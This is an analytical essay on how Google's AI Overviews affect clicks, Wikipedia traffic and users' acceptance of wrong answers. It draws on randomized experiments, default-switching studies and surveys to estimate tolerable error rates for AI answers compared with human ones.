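The regression can't show that overviews cause people to click less, because Google decides which searches get one. "How tall is the Eiffel Tower" and "how do I renew my passport" are both six-word questions with a noun and a verb, so the regression treats them alike. But the first may need no click, with or without an overview, while the second leads to a government form. If Google shows overviews more often for the first kind, people will click less on pages with overviews even if the overviews don't change anyone's behavior.

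### Removing the overview

In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) avoided this problem by randomly choosing who saw overviews. In January 2026, they recruited 1,065 Americans who used Chrome on a desktop computer and had them run a browser extension for two weeks. For 374 of them, the extension removed every overview and moved the other results up to fill the gap. Another 396 saw Google's usual page, and the extension sent the remaining 295 to AI Mode.

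Google produced an overview for about 42% of searches in the first two groups. These were people's own searches, so 42% is probably closer to everyday desktop use than the 13.7% that Xu and colleagues found for trending searches. At that rate, and with the 9% error rate from Oumi's test, Google would give about 22 million wrong answers an hour.

On these searches, people clicked through to outside websites an average of 0.61 times when the extension hid the overview and 0.38 times when it didn't, a drop of 38%. They clicked on no outside website in 54% of searches without overviews and 72% of searches with them, a relative rise of 33%. On searches that didn't trigger an overview, the two groups behaved alike, which suggests that the extension had no other effect. The updated abstract of *The Impact of Google AI Overviews on Publisher Traffic and User Experience* (Agarwal, 2026) reports a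 drop of 39.8% and a rise of 34.5%.

Pew's figures imply almost the same relative drop. People clicked an ordinary result in 8% of visits with an AI answer and a cited source in 1%, for a total of 9%, which is 40% below the 15% for visits without one. Differences in the types of search may therefore explain little of Pew's gap, although the match could be partly luck, since the participants, devices and years differed. Click rates are much lower in Pew's data, probably in part because Pew looked only at the next page each person visited.

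Most searches that show an overview and end without a click would have ended that way anyway. Out of 100 searches with an overview, 72 had no click to an outside site. About 54 would have had none if Google had shown only links, so the overview accounts for the other 18. Nearly all of the effect came from overviews at the very top of the page, where Google put more than 80% of them. Overviews lower down made no difference to clicks, although Google may place them there for different kinds of search.

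Removing overviews did not make people less satisfied. After two weeks, both groups rated their satisfaction with Google, the quality of the information and the ease of finding it at about 4 out of 5. More than 95% had noticed no change to their search pages or weren't sure. If overviews add so little to the ordinary links, their benefit *b* is small, and the tolerable error rate is lower than it would be for a feature people would miss. But ratings on a five-point scale may not reflect a few seconds saved on each search, and they can't reflect mistakes that readers never discovered.

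The experiment doesn't settle whether overviews make people search more, as Google says they do. People without overviews made about 5 fewer searches than the control group's average of 98, but the margin of error was about 17 in either direction.

### Visits to Wikipedia

If overviews stop people from opening sources, Wikipedia should lose visitors, since it is one of the sites that overviews cite most. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026) tested this in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*. Google launched overviews in the United States first, so the researchers compared the change in traffic to English articles with the change for the same articles in other languages, whose readers mostly had no overviews yet. The difference between the two changes is the estimated effect of overviews on traffic.

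The first version of Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan's study, from February 2026, estimated the loss in traffic at about 15%. It compared daily views of 52,262 English articles with those of their Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese and Portuguese versions between October 2023 and August 2024. A revision later that year lowered the estimate to about 5%. It counts only visits that come directly from search engines and compares English articles with German and French ones, with about 500,000 articles in each pairing. English search traffic fell by 5.5% relative to German and 4.8% relative to French, or about 100 million visits a month.

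The estimate still depends heavily on the comparison. The drop is 16.5% against Japanese articles, but Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan treat that figure only as support for the direction of the effect, because Japanese Wikipedia has a very different audience and the comparison covers a shorter period.

The revised estimate is easier to reconcile with the browser experiment. If overviews appeared on 18% of searches and cut clicks by 38% on those, total clicks would fall by about 7%. The effect on English Wikipedia should be smaller, because many of its readers live outside the United States. But people may visit Wikipedia mostly for the kinds of questions that trigger overviews, which would make the effect larger.

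### Two readings of a missing click

Someone who doesn't click may have found a good answer in the overview, given up, or accepted a wrong answer. Search engineers call the first case "good abandonment" and have long had trouble identifying it.

*Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (Hwang, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) describes how Microsoft tries to measure whether searches succeed. Trained judges watched recordings of search sessions and decided whether each search had succeeded. They judged 53% of 1,895 searches without a click successful, compared with 93.5% of 5,009 searches with a click. Microsoft deliberately included extra sessions that were hard to interpret, so these percentages don't apply to searches in general, but they show that searches without a click often fail.

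The judges assessed whether people seemed to have found what they wanted, but couldn't tell whether the information was true. A parent who reads the wrong dose of a medicine and closes the browser would probably look successful. Microsoft's software, which was trained on the judges' decisions, uses similar signs to assess searches without a click. Signs of satisfaction include spending some time on the results page, scanning little of it and not struggling to rephrase the search. Someone who accepts a wrong answer would behave the same way.

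A missing click can mean both that the answer satisfied the reader and that the reader never checked it. A company that relied on missing clicks alone would count a wrong answer that the reader believed as a success. Microsoft uses them alongside other measures. Even with detailed records of scrolling and timing, its software correctly classified only 68% of searches without a click, so outsiders who have only click data can infer even less about any one search.

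Clicks are also an imperfect sign of checking. People click to buy something or to read more, and they can check an overview without clicking by reading the text under the links below it. Not checking is reasonable when little is at stake, as with film times. Agarwal and Sen left the breakdown by type of query for later versions of their paper, so this version doesn't show whether people click more often after an overview about medicine.

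### How rarely people change a default

People who distrust AI answers could avoid them instead of checking them. Research on search engines suggests that few would, and that their inaction is hard to interpret.

Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, ran an experiment with 2,354 American desktop users, 96% of whom mostly used Google. They required one group to choose a default search engine and helped them set it up. Of the Google users in that group, 1.2% switched to Bing. They offered another group $10 to make Bing the default for two days, after which people were free to switch back. Of the Google users in that group, 81% accepted, and 46% of those who accepted were still using Bing two months later.

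The first result suggests that most people keep Google because they prefer it, or at least think they do. The second shows that many people also keep a default they didn't choose. Of those who stayed with Bing, 38% said they preferred it, but 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or were too lazy to. Allcott and colleagues estimate that 34% of users are persistently inattentive, meaning they wouldn't switch even if they strongly preferred the alternative, and that the effort of switching hardly matters for everyone else.

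Regulators have had mixed results with changes to default settings. Decarolis, Li and Paternollo (2025), in *Competition and Defaults in Online Search*, estimate that such changes reduced Google's market share by less than one percentage point in the European Economic Area and by more than ten in Russia and Turkey. Allcott and colleagues cite the 2024 US ruling that Google had broken competition law, according to which the company spends $26 billion a year to be the default on browsers and Android devices. Google evidently thinks defaults matter, which suggests that people don't readily change their search engine.

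Firefox offers the closest evidence on AI features. After users demanded it, Mozilla added a switch to the browser that turns all of them off. According to The Next Web's *Firefox’s AI kill switch exists. Only 1% of users have flipped it*, 1% of users have used the switch and another 3% have turned off some of the features. The other 96% may like the features, ignore them or not know about the switch. The experiment with Bing suggests that all three groups exist, so an unused switch is weak evidence that people have consented to a feature's errors. It also means that a switch for AI Overviews would protect fewer people than would want to use it.

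People act when they dislike a change enough. Participants sent to AI Mode for every search in Agarwal and Sen's experiment dropped out much more often than the others, and some installed other extensions that forced Google to show only links. Those who stayed rated their search experience at about 3 out of 5 instead of 4. But AI Mode replaced the whole results page, and hardly anyone noticed when overviews disappeared.

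People may tend to put up with errors. Allcott and colleagues paid people to try Bing and, for some of them, secretly reversed the order of its results so that the least relevant came first. These participants rated Bing's quality lower, but its market share among them fell by only 3.4 percentage points, a drop too small to distinguish from chance. The true effect could be as large as 9 points. Still, a search company can't be sure that users will leave if its answers get worse, so it has less commercial reason to fix mistakes than it would if they did.

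### User checking as a safeguard

Few people appear to open the links in an overview, which weakens the argument a company might make that those links justify a higher error rate. Going by Pew's figures, about 10 of every 1,000 people who saw a wrong answer would open a cited source. In an essay on their experiment, Agarwal and Sen report that links inside overviews drew about 8% of all clicks. If that means clicks on pages with an overview, it amounts to about three per 100 searches.

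The formula for the tolerable error rate shows how much such clicks could help. Suppose readers accept 90% of right answers and everyone except those who click believes a wrong one. The table compares two assumptions about which clicks expose the mistake.

| Clicks that expose the mistake | Wrong answers accepted | Tolerable error if a wrong answer costs 4*b* | Tolerable error if it costs 100*b* |
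|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks on a cited source (1% of visits) | 99% | 19% | 0.9% |
| Clicks on any outside site (28% of searches) | 72% | 24% | 1.2% |

The second row assumes that every visit to any website, for any purpose, reveals the error. This greatly overstates how often links expose mistakes, yet it raises the tolerable error rate by only about a third. Both rows assume that people are equally likely to click a link whether the answer is right or wrong, and that they believe the answer if they don't click. Some readers will recognize a mistake without clicking, which would raise both limits, but only controlled experiments can show how many.

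These results don't show that people check built-in answers less than they check an assistant's. Among participants who stayed in AI Mode, 70% of conversations led to no outside click, compared with 72% of searches with an overview. The questions differed, and these participants had not chosen AI Mode, but a conversational product doesn't seem to prompt more checking. Overviews reduced clicks more among people who were comfortable with AI tools (by 0.28 per search) than among the rest (by 0.15). People who are comfortable with AI are presumably the most likely to choose to use an assistant, so if clicks reflect checking, people who choose an assistant may check less than those who never asked for AI.

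The clearer difference between the two kinds of product is that inattentive people never open an assistant, and so never see its mistakes, but they leave AI answers on when those are a default feature.

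## Controlled experiments: do people notice wrong answers?

An experimenter can plant an answer known to be wrong and then ask people what they believe, a question browsing records can't answer. Bink, Risius and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell Me?*, did this with a working copy of a search results page. They gave each of 261 people one of three medical questions to look up: whether antioxidants help women who have trouble conceiving, whether melatonin helps with jet lag, or whether traction (stretching the spine) helps with lower back pain. According to Cochrane reviews, which pool the results of clinical trials, only melatonin helps.

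One group of 88 people saw ordinary links. Another 81 also saw an AI overview at the top, which the researchers had instructed to give the wrong answer whenever someone searched for the medical question directly. Everyone could type any search and open any result. In the links-only group, 65.9% answered correctly, compared with 43.2% in the overview group. Average confidence was about the same, at 5.33 out of 7 with links only and 5.27 with the overview, so people who had absorbed the mistake had no feeling of doubt to prompt them to check it.

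In the second group, 56.8% gave the overview's wrong answer, compared with 34.1% of the people who had only links. The overview accounts for the difference of 22.7 percentage points. If it prevented no wrong answers, it misled about a third of the people who would otherwise have answered correctly. The groups were small, so the true difference could be anywhere from 8 to 37 points.

The effect probably varied widely between the three questions. Of the 85 people who looked up melatonin, 89.4% were right, even though about two-thirds of them had a wrong overview on the page (a third group, with an added chatbot, saw it too). Even if all nine mistakes came from those people, only about one in six followed the overview. Melatonin was the only question with the answer yes, and the text under the links supported yes about twice as often as no. A false "no" would therefore have contradicted more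 of the page than a false "yes". AI overviews on Chinese search engines were also less accurate when the right answer was no, so they may be wrong most often when the links are least likely to contradict them.

People may be easier to mislead outside the laboratory. With the wrong overview on the page, 64.2% of participants opened at least one search result, but in Agarwal and Sen's browser experiment, people clicked through to a website in only 28% of searches with an overview. However, someone with a bad back has more reason to check an answer than a participant paid £1 for a seven-minute study.

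### The break-even error rate

These results make it possible to estimate how many wrong answers would cancel out the benefit of the right ones. Let *g* be the increase in the share of people who answer correctly when they see a right AI answer, and *l* the decrease when they see a wrong one. If a share *e* of the AI's answers are wrong, showing them changes people's accuracy by (1 − *e*)·*g* − *e·l*. The change is positive as long as

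*e* < *g* / (*g* + *l*)

This is the earlier rule for showing or withholding an answer, counting only people's accuracy. Bink and colleagues' result gives 0.227 for *l*. They had no group with a correct overview, so *g* is unknown, and the table includes several possible values.

| Gain from a right answer (*g*) | Break-even error rate | Range, if *l* is between 8 and 37 points |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 47% | 35–71% |
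| 10 points | 31% | 21–55% |
| 5 points | 18% | 12–38% |
| 2 points | 8% | 5–20% |

The gain from right answers can't exceed 34.1 points here, because 65.9% of people were right without any help. It will be smaller when the links already lead most people to the right answer. An AI answer that repeats what anyone could find in the first result therefore has to be much more accurate than one that settles something people can't work out for themselves. To make up for the wrong answers, right ones would need to raise people's accuracy by at least 2.2 points at the 9% error rate from Oumi's test, and by at least 6.5 points at the 22.2% rate from the errors that physicians had named in advance.

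People don't always do better with a good model's help. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of research on how people handle AI mistakes, describes a medical experiment by Bean and colleagues. Members of the public who used leading language models were no better at identifying a patient's condition or deciding where to seek care than people using their ordinary resources. The models did better on their own than the people using them.

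The break-even rate doesn't depend on how serious the question is. If a false belief about a drug does 1,000 times as much harm as one about a film, the gain from right answers and the loss from wrong ones both become 1,000 times larger. In the earlier table of tolerable errors, the limit fell steeply as the stakes rose, but the two cases differ in what a right answer adds. If the links would have given the reader the correct dose anyway, the AI can save only a minute, so even rare mistakes are too many. If the links would have misled the reader, a right answer prevents as much harm as a wrong one causes. A limit for medical answers should therefore depend on how well people do without the AI, as well as on the danger.

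The calculation assumes that moving one person from right to wrong does as much harm as moving another from wrong to right does good. That isn't always true, since believing in a useless but harmless treatment may do less harm than missing one that works. The calculation also assumes that the AI gets the same sorts of questions wrong as it gets right, and that people believe it at the same rate however often it errs. The value of *l* comes from only three questions, one of which seems to have misled hardly anyone.

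In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*, Møller, Pierri and colleagues (2026) measured both the gain and the loss from using an AI assistant, though with videos instead of web pages. They asked 917 people nine questions each about short clips on a robbery at the Louvre, the Olympics and the loss of the Titan submersible. Some people had only the clips. Others also had a chat assistant that could answer questions about the clips, and for one of these groups it switched to plausible wrong answers for the last three questions.

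Among people who hadn't watched the relevant part of the clip, a helpful assistant raised accuracy by 27 percentage points for clips under a minute and 35 points for longer ones. The deceptive assistant lowered it by 29 and 32 points. These results imply a break-even error rate of about 50%, but that estimate is too high because having an assistant made people less likely to watch the relevant part. People without an assistant watched it for 75% of questions. Those with the deceptive assistant watched it for only 55% of questions about short clips and 40% of those about long ones.

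A rough correction assumes that people skipped the clips as often with the helpful assistant as with the deceptive one, and that people without an assistant watched short and long clips equally often. The gain then shrinks to about 8 points for short clips and 11 for long ones, while the loss is about 24 and 34 points. The break-even error rate is about 25% in both cases, which is half of what the uncorrected figures suggest but still well above the 9% in Oumi's test. Checking a video also takes longer than checking a web page, so the loss may be smaller in ordinary search.

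As in the medical experiment, most people didn't sense that anything was wrong. Average confidence stayed at about 4.5 out of 5 whether the assistant was helpful, deceptive or absent. A few did become suspicious. For short clips, people asked the assistant and then watched the relevant part for 15.7% of answers when it was deceptive, compared with 7.9% when it was helpful.

### Learning how far to trust an assistant

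Experience might improve trust calibration, the match between how much people rely on a system and how often it is right. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that tested this. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and then discussed five of them with an adviser. In the first four conversations, the researchers told the adviser to always argue for the right answer with some participants and the wrong answer with others. In the fifth, they told the adviser to disagree with every participant, and recorded how often participants changed their minds.

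The third experiment had 420 students. The fifth question was one the participant had answered correctly with high confidence (95% on average), so the AI had to argue for a false answer. The table shows how often it succeeded in conversation.

| | AI was right four times | AI was wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| People learned the correct answer after each conversation | 67% | 21% |
| People never learned the correct answers | 38% | 48% |

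With feedback, people could tell the good adviser from the bad one. Without it, nearly half of them still gave up a correct answer on the advice of an adviser that had been wrong every time. The gap between 38% and 48% could be due to chance. In an earlier experiment without feedback, participants were very unsure about the fifth question, which is closer to most searches. The AI persuaded 90% of people after four right answers and 89% after four wrong ones.

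People who learned that the AI had been right four times accepted its false answer more often than people who got the same good advice without confirmation (67% compared with 38%). If greater accuracy makes people trust search answers more, some of the benefit could disappear. Suppose a company cut its error rate from 9% to 5%, and readers responded by accepting 67% of wrong answers instead of 38%. The share of answers that mislead someone would stay at about 3.4%. Real readers may not react this strongly, but a company that measured only accuracy would miss the problem if they did.

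People trusted the AI before it had a track record. In the fourth experiment, which compared GPT-5 with human advisers, GPT-5 changed the minds of 83% of the people who disagreed with it in the first conversation, compared with 50% for the human advisers. Because trust in the AI started high, good results had little room to raise it, though bad results could still lower it.

Knowing something about the subject helped people notice wrong answers. Jones and colleagues estimate that when people were 90% sure of their original answer, the AI was about 17 percentage points more persuasive when it was right than when it was wrong. When they were 50% sure, the difference was about one point. People usually search for things they don't know, so they will often be this unsure.

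In the conversations that allow a fair comparison, the AI persuaded 81% of people who disagreed with it when it was right and 71% when it was wrong. If readers accepted search answers at those rates, and a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a right one does good, the tolerable error rate would be 22%. The acceptance rates of 90% and 80% assumed earlier give the same result.

An AI Overview is probably less persuasive than these advisers, which had instructions to persuade and could respond to objections. When the AI gave only a one-line answer, with no reasons and no feedback, it persuaded just 16% to 19% of people in the third experiment. An overview gives reasons and links but can't respond to objections, so its effect probably lies between those of the one-line answer and the conversation. Bink and colleagues' wrong overview fits that range, as it misled about a third of the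 people who would otherwise have been right.

### How often searchers find out they were misled

Jones and colleagues argue that quick, clear feedback is rare in everyday life, but they didn't measure how rare it is. People mostly ask an AI about things they can't judge themselves. The consequences of bad advice about diet or money may take years to appear, and by then other causes could explain them.

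Whether searchers discover that an answer was wrong depends on the subject. Someone who relies on the wrong opening hours for a museum will find it closed. Someone who takes a useless remedy for a cold will recover anyway, and may credit the remedy. A searcher may never discover that a statement about a historical event or a local plumber was false. People therefore learn about everyday mistakes from experience more often than they learn about many of the serious ones.

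Opening the cited sources would give readers quicker feedback, but they do so on only 1% of visits in Pew's browsing records. If 9% of overviews are wrong and every click on a source exposes any mistake, a reader would discover a mistake this way about once in every 1,100 overviews, or once every year and a half at two overviews a day. The 21% in the table, by contrast, came from people who saw four mistakes exposed in a row.

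### Some people always check and others never do

An average acceptance rate can hide large differences between people. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six difficult factual questions, such as which South American country has the most plant species after Brazil. A chatbot's answer appeared automatically beside each question and was right half the time. Participants could question the chatbot, press a button to search the web or use any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

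Eighty-two people opened at least one website other than an AI tool for every one of the six questions, 63 never did, and only 54 did so for some questions and not others. Whether the chatbot was right made no measurable difference to whether people opened a website, so they weren't noticing bad answers and checking those. Their general attitude mattered more, since people who trusted chatbots were much less likely to look elsewhere. People also searched more when they thought a question was too hard for the chatbot.

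For someone who believes every answer without checking, the tolerable error rate is 20% when a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a right one does good, and 1% when it does 100 times as much. A company that assumed its readers accepted 90% of right answers but only 40% of wrong ones would set those limits at 36% and 2.2%, about twice as high as they should be for people who never check.

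Checking didn't reliably help either. People who opened more ordinary websites were no more accurate, though those who consulted a second AI tool did somewhat better. Yazan and colleagues chose questions for which web pages give conflicting or partly correct answers, so ordinary searching probably works better on easier questions. People may also have searched more when they were confused, which would hide any benefit. Still, for questions like these, a company can't assume that a reader who follows a link will find the mistake.

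### The pull of whatever comes first

Many people will read an AI Overview before the links below it. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, measured how much the order matters for Amazon's AI summaries of customer reviews. They rewrote the real summaries to create a positive and a negative version for each of four products. They showed 278 people a product description, then the summary and four customer reviews in either order. After each step, participants rated the product on a five-point scale.

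According to the study's statistical model, a summary moved people's opinion towards its verdict by about 0.9 points when they read it before the reviews, and by about 0.4 points when they read it afterwards. Negative summaries had the largest effect, shifting opinion by about 1.5 points when they came first, compared with 0.3 for positive ones. Customer reviews had about the same effect whether people read them first or second, and when the summary and the reviews disagreed, people moved further towards the reviews.

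A second source can therefore correct a mistaken first impression if people read it. Everyone in this experiment had to read the reviews, but someone who reads an AI Overview and then closes the page doesn't see the correction.

Many participants didn't realize how much the summary had influenced them. They ranked it as more helpful than the reviews in 15.6% of cases, but it moved their ratings more than the reviews did in about 28%. People with a low opinion of AI may therefore still be influenced by it. However, the participants were judging products for an imaginary friend, and might have read more carefully if their own money had been at stake.

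The effect of position is smaller in an experiment that used search pages. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 people mock search results on one of four debated health topics. Some pages had no AI summary, and others had one at the top or in the middle that stressed either benefits or harms. Seeing a summary shifted attitudes towards its position by about a quarter of a standard deviation (a measure of how much people's answers vary), which is a small effect, though it came from a single short text.

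Putting the summary at the top of the page instead of the middle increased its effect on attitudes by 0.10 standard deviations for summaries about benefits and 0.17 for those about harms. Position had no clear effect on what people intended to do or which policies they supported. If the overall effect is roughly the average of the two positions, a summary in the middle still moved attitudes by almost 0.2 standard deviations. Moving AI Overviews down the page would weaken their influence but not remove it.

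Xu, Dash and colleagues also found that summaries generally had more influence on people who trusted AI. This fits the checking behavior in the chatbot experiment and suggests that the people most likely to choose an assistant may be the easiest for it to mislead.

### Warnings, citations and marked uncertainty

AI answers that influence people less aren't necessarily safer, because people may also ignore right answers. The tolerable error rate rises only if a design change makes people reject a larger share of wrong answers than of right ones. Suppose readers accept 90% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones. The table compares two warnings that make people half as likely to accept an answer that carries them. One appears on every answer, and the other appears on only 60% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones.

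| Design | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Tolerable error if a wrong answer costs 4 times the benefit | If it costs 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 90% | 80% | 22% | 1.1% |
| Warning on every answer | 45% | 40% | 22% | 1.1% |
| Warning on doubtful answers | 86% | 56% | 28% | 1.5% |

The general warning prevents half of the harm but also half of the benefit, so it doesn't justify a higher error rate. The selective warning raises the acceptable error rate by roughly a third, even though it misses 40% of the mistakes.

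Real general warnings have even less effect than the one in the table. Blanchard and colleagues conclude that such warnings are among the easiest measures for organizations to adopt, but have the weakest and most mixed results. Telling medical students that ChatGPT can make mistakes didn't change how they used its diagnostic advice. In another experiment, measures that drew attention to the source of a text made people more skeptical of AI in general without reducing the influence of particular false claims. The participants who readily believed a consistently wrong adviser had been told that it "may not always be correct" and asked to think critically. There was no group without this warning, so its effect is unknown, but it plainly didn't stop participants from believing wrong answers. Google's notice about mistakes in overviews is the same kind of warning.

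Blanchard and colleagues report that people rely less on wrong answers when these come with sources or contain visible inconsistencies. An explanation without sources can make an answer seem complete and people more likely to accept it, whether it is right or wrong. Sources make an answer easier to check, but the experiment that Aral and colleagues cite found that references raise trust even when they are wrong. Both results can hold if citations help readers who open them and reassure those who don't. People rarely click on cited sources in everyday searching, so reassurance could easily be the larger effect.

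Marking the doubtful parts of an answer comes closest to the selective warning in the table. One method highlights the words in which the model has little confidence. The review lists it among the measures that have changed people's behavior, but describes it as harder to put into a real product. Another method adjusts the wording of an explanation to match the model's confidence. In one experiment, this narrowed the gap between how confident users were and how often the model was right. Both methods work only if the model's confidence tends to be lower when it is wrong. A mistake made with full confidence would be unmarked, and readers might trust it more as a result.

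Describing where a system tends to fail also looks promising. In an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, such descriptions helped people detect errors in three kinds of task. A search engine could, for example, show a notice that its answers often leave out warnings about medicines, which would be more informative than a general statement that AI makes mistakes.

Spatharioti and colleagues tested highlighting in AI search with people choosing a car. According to Møller and colleagues' summary, people using AI search finished faster than those using ordinary search. They were about as accurate when the AI was right, but relied on it too much when it was wrong. They were also more satisfied with AI search, even when it led them to less accurate decisions. Kim and colleagues varied how an AI expressed uncertainty about medical questions and also let people search the web. According to Yazan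 and colleagues, searching made people more accurate, but those with the AI still did worse overall than those without it.

Encouraging people to think for themselves did not clearly protect them from a wrong overview. The third group in Bink and colleagues' experiment saw the same wrong overview but also had a chatbot that taught them how to judge sources and refused to answer the medical question. In this group, 52.2% answered correctly, nine points more than in the group with the wrong overview alone, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. Bink and colleagues describe the third group's performance as matching that of the group with links only, although it was 13.7 points lower and the experiment was too small to rule out a real loss. Conversations with the chatbot lasted about three minutes on average, and only 42.4% of the group opened any search result. Several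 participants complained that the chatbot kept asking questions instead of giving them an answer.

An assistant's tone also matters. In the six-question experiment, half of the participants used a chatbot with emojis and friendly phrases. Their odds of agreeing with a wrong answer were about twice as high as with the neutral version. The increase for right answers was too small to distinguish from chance. An overview's plain style may therefore be safer than the friendly style of many assistants, which is a small reason not to give assistants the looser limit.

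### The missing experiment on choice

None of these experiments randomly assigned people to get the same errors either in a built-in answer or in an assistant they could choose to open, so they can't show whether choosing an AI makes people more careful with it. The medical experiment showed its overview to everyone in the group, as a search engine does, and the wrong answer lowered accuracy by 22.7 points. In the video experiment, people could decide whether to ask the assistant, and its wrong answers lowered accuracy by roughly 24 to 34 points. The loss in the video experiment was at least as large, but the tasks were too different to infer much about the effect of choice.

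People who open an assistant may differ from those who don't, and opening it may also change how they treat its answers. A direct test would have to separate these effects. An experimenter could ask all participants whether they want an AI answer, then randomly assign half to see one only if they asked for it and the other half to see one on the results page regardless. Among people who wanted an AI answer, any difference between the two halves would come from having chosen it. Among people who saw one regardless, any difference between those who had wanted it and those who hadn't would come from the kind of person who chooses AI.

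If choosing a feature makes people more careful, the same person needs more protection once the feature changes from opt-in to default. If the difference comes from who opts in, existing users need no extra protection after the change, and the error limit should depend on how the new users behave. The experiment would need only about 290 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the acceptance of wrong answers from 70% to 80%.

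But a difference of that size would hardly affect the limit. If readers accept 90% of right answers and a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a right one does good, accepting 80% of wrong answers instead of 70% lowers the tolerable error rate from 24% to 22%. Differences in checking alone could justify a limit ten times stricter for built-in answers only if they were much larger. Suppose the harm is 100 times the benefit and readers of built-in answers accept 80% of wrong ones. People using a chosen assistant would then have to accept only about 7% of its wrong answers, while still accepting 90% of the right ones. In Jones and colleagues' third experiment, the only people who accepted so few wrong answers (6%) were reading a one-line hint from an AI that they knew had been wrong four times out of four.

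## Surveys: what error rates people say they would accept

People may want a stricter limit on errors in built-in answers than in an assistant's, even if they check both equally carefully. No published survey appears to have asked the public how many wrong search answers they would accept. The closest evidence comes from studies of hospitals and self-driving cars that asked people what failure rate they would accept from a machine and from a person.

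### A hospital's limits for colleagues and software

*Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* (Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues, 2023) describes a survey at a radiology department in Copenhagen. The team had spent almost a year planning to use AI to diagnose knee osteoarthritis from X-rays, but had no figure for how many mistakes to allow when the software misdiagnosed its first patient. To find one, they asked staff at a meeting in February 2022 how often radiologists and reporting radiographers "may" make mistakes when reporting on knee osteoarthritis, and then asked the same about AI models. On average, the 44 people in the analysis accepted an error rate of 11.3% from colleagues and 6.8% from AI.

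The result is fragile. Lenskjold and colleagues left out a 45th person, who would have accepted an error rate of 30% from colleagues and 80% from AI. Including that person would make the averages about 11.7% for colleagues and 8.4% for AI, a difference that could be due to chance. Everyone also answered the question about colleagues first, which may have influenced their answers about AI.

The error rate staff would accept from colleagues was close to the actual human error rate. In earlier research, human readers differed from experts on 10–14% of these X-rays, and the department's own software was wrong on 13%. The 6.8% limit for software would therefore have ruled out software that did about as well as people. Lenskjold and colleagues suggest that staff forgive colleagues they know and like, and expect a person to learn from a mistake, which approved medical software usually can't do.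 They answer the question in their title "Not necessarily", because slightly less accurate software may be worth having where radiologists are scarce.

### Cars four to five times as safe

People may be unable to name an acceptable rate of death, so Liu, Wang and Vincent, in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, estimated it indirectly. They surveyed 1,048 people in South Korea and China, telling a random half that self-driving cars would provide all future daily transport. Participants rated a series of risks, such as one death a year for every 10,000 people, from "never accept" to "fully accept". The researchers fitted separate curves for self-driving and human-driven cars, showing how acceptance fell as the risk rose. They then compared the levels of risk that the same share of people would accept for each kind of car.

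| Harm | South Korea: times safer than human drivers | China: times safer than human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Injury | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| Death | 5.5 | 4.7 |

In a follow-up, 120 South Koreans read about a self-driving taxi five times as safe as the average human driver. They found its risk as acceptable as another group found an ordinary taxi's, but they were still more afraid of it. When the two taxis were equally safe, people accepted less risk from the self-driving one, mainly because they trusted it less.

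If a 10% error rate were tolerable for answers written by people, the limit for AI would be about 6% using the hospital's ratio and about 2% using the ratio for fatal crashes. Both limits would apply to every AI answer, however the reader came to see it, so a double standard between people and machines doesn't justify a stricter limit for AI Overviews than for ChatGPT. Respondents to the first car survey may have been reacting partly to a lack of choice, since it described a future in which self-driving cars had replaced all others, but the taxi surveys found the same reluctance about a single ride.

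### Other tests of the double standard

Most of the other medical evidence is consistent with this. In *Women’s perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography*, a Swedish interview study, participants accepted missed cancers much more readily from radiologists than from AI. They felt that people naturally make mistakes, while most expected technology in healthcare to make none. Two also reasoned that a radiologist might miss a few cancers in a day, while a flaw in the software could affect far more patients. This concern also applies to a search engine that gives everyone the same wrong answer.

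Having a person check the AI doesn't necessarily make people more lenient. *A survey of clinicians on the use of artificial intelligence* asked roughly 630 eye, skin and radiology specialists how good the software should be. For disease screening, 64.1% wanted it to outperform the average specialist, and 80.1% wanted the same of software that helps a specialist reach a diagnosis, even though the specialist could overrule it.

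By contrast, *The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions* found that patients with macular disease, which damages central vision, cared most about the error rate and the presence of a second reader, and little about whether a human or an AI made the decision. The study used a conjoint analysis, which infers how much each feature of a service matters from how people rank combinations of features. Patients also had almost no preference between a human and an AI as the second reader. Some wrote that AI should not be used at all, but the rankings didn't reflect that objection. The double standard may therefore come partly from asking about people and machines separately, which invites a comparison between them.

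### Trust in AI search answers

Surveys about search usually ask whether people trust AI answers, and trust is harder to turn into an error limit. Pew Research Center surveyed 5,153 US adults in August 2025 for *Americans have mixed feelings about AI summaries in search results*. Among those who had seen such summaries, 53% had at least some trust in the information, but only 6% trusted it a lot. Some trust is reasonable for a feature that is wrong 9% of the time, so the answers don't show that people consider the error rate too high.

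Survey wording greatly affects how much distrust people report. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) draws on an online survey of about 2,000 people in each of six countries: Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the UK and the US. Half of those who had seen AI search answers said they trusted them, much as in Pew's survey. But between a quarter and a third chose "neither trust nor distrust", which leaves at most a quarter who distrusted them. In Pew's results, which list no neutral answer, 46% had little or no trust.

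Estimates of strong trust among Americans also vary. Two of the figures in the table come from PPC Land, a marketing news site.

| Survey | Date | What people judged | Share with the most trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ipsos, for Google | September–October 2025 | AI tools, for accurate information | 3% |
| Pew | August 2025 | AI summaries in search, among people who had seen them | 6% |
| Morning Consult, for Yelp | February 2026 | AI search platforms | 15% |

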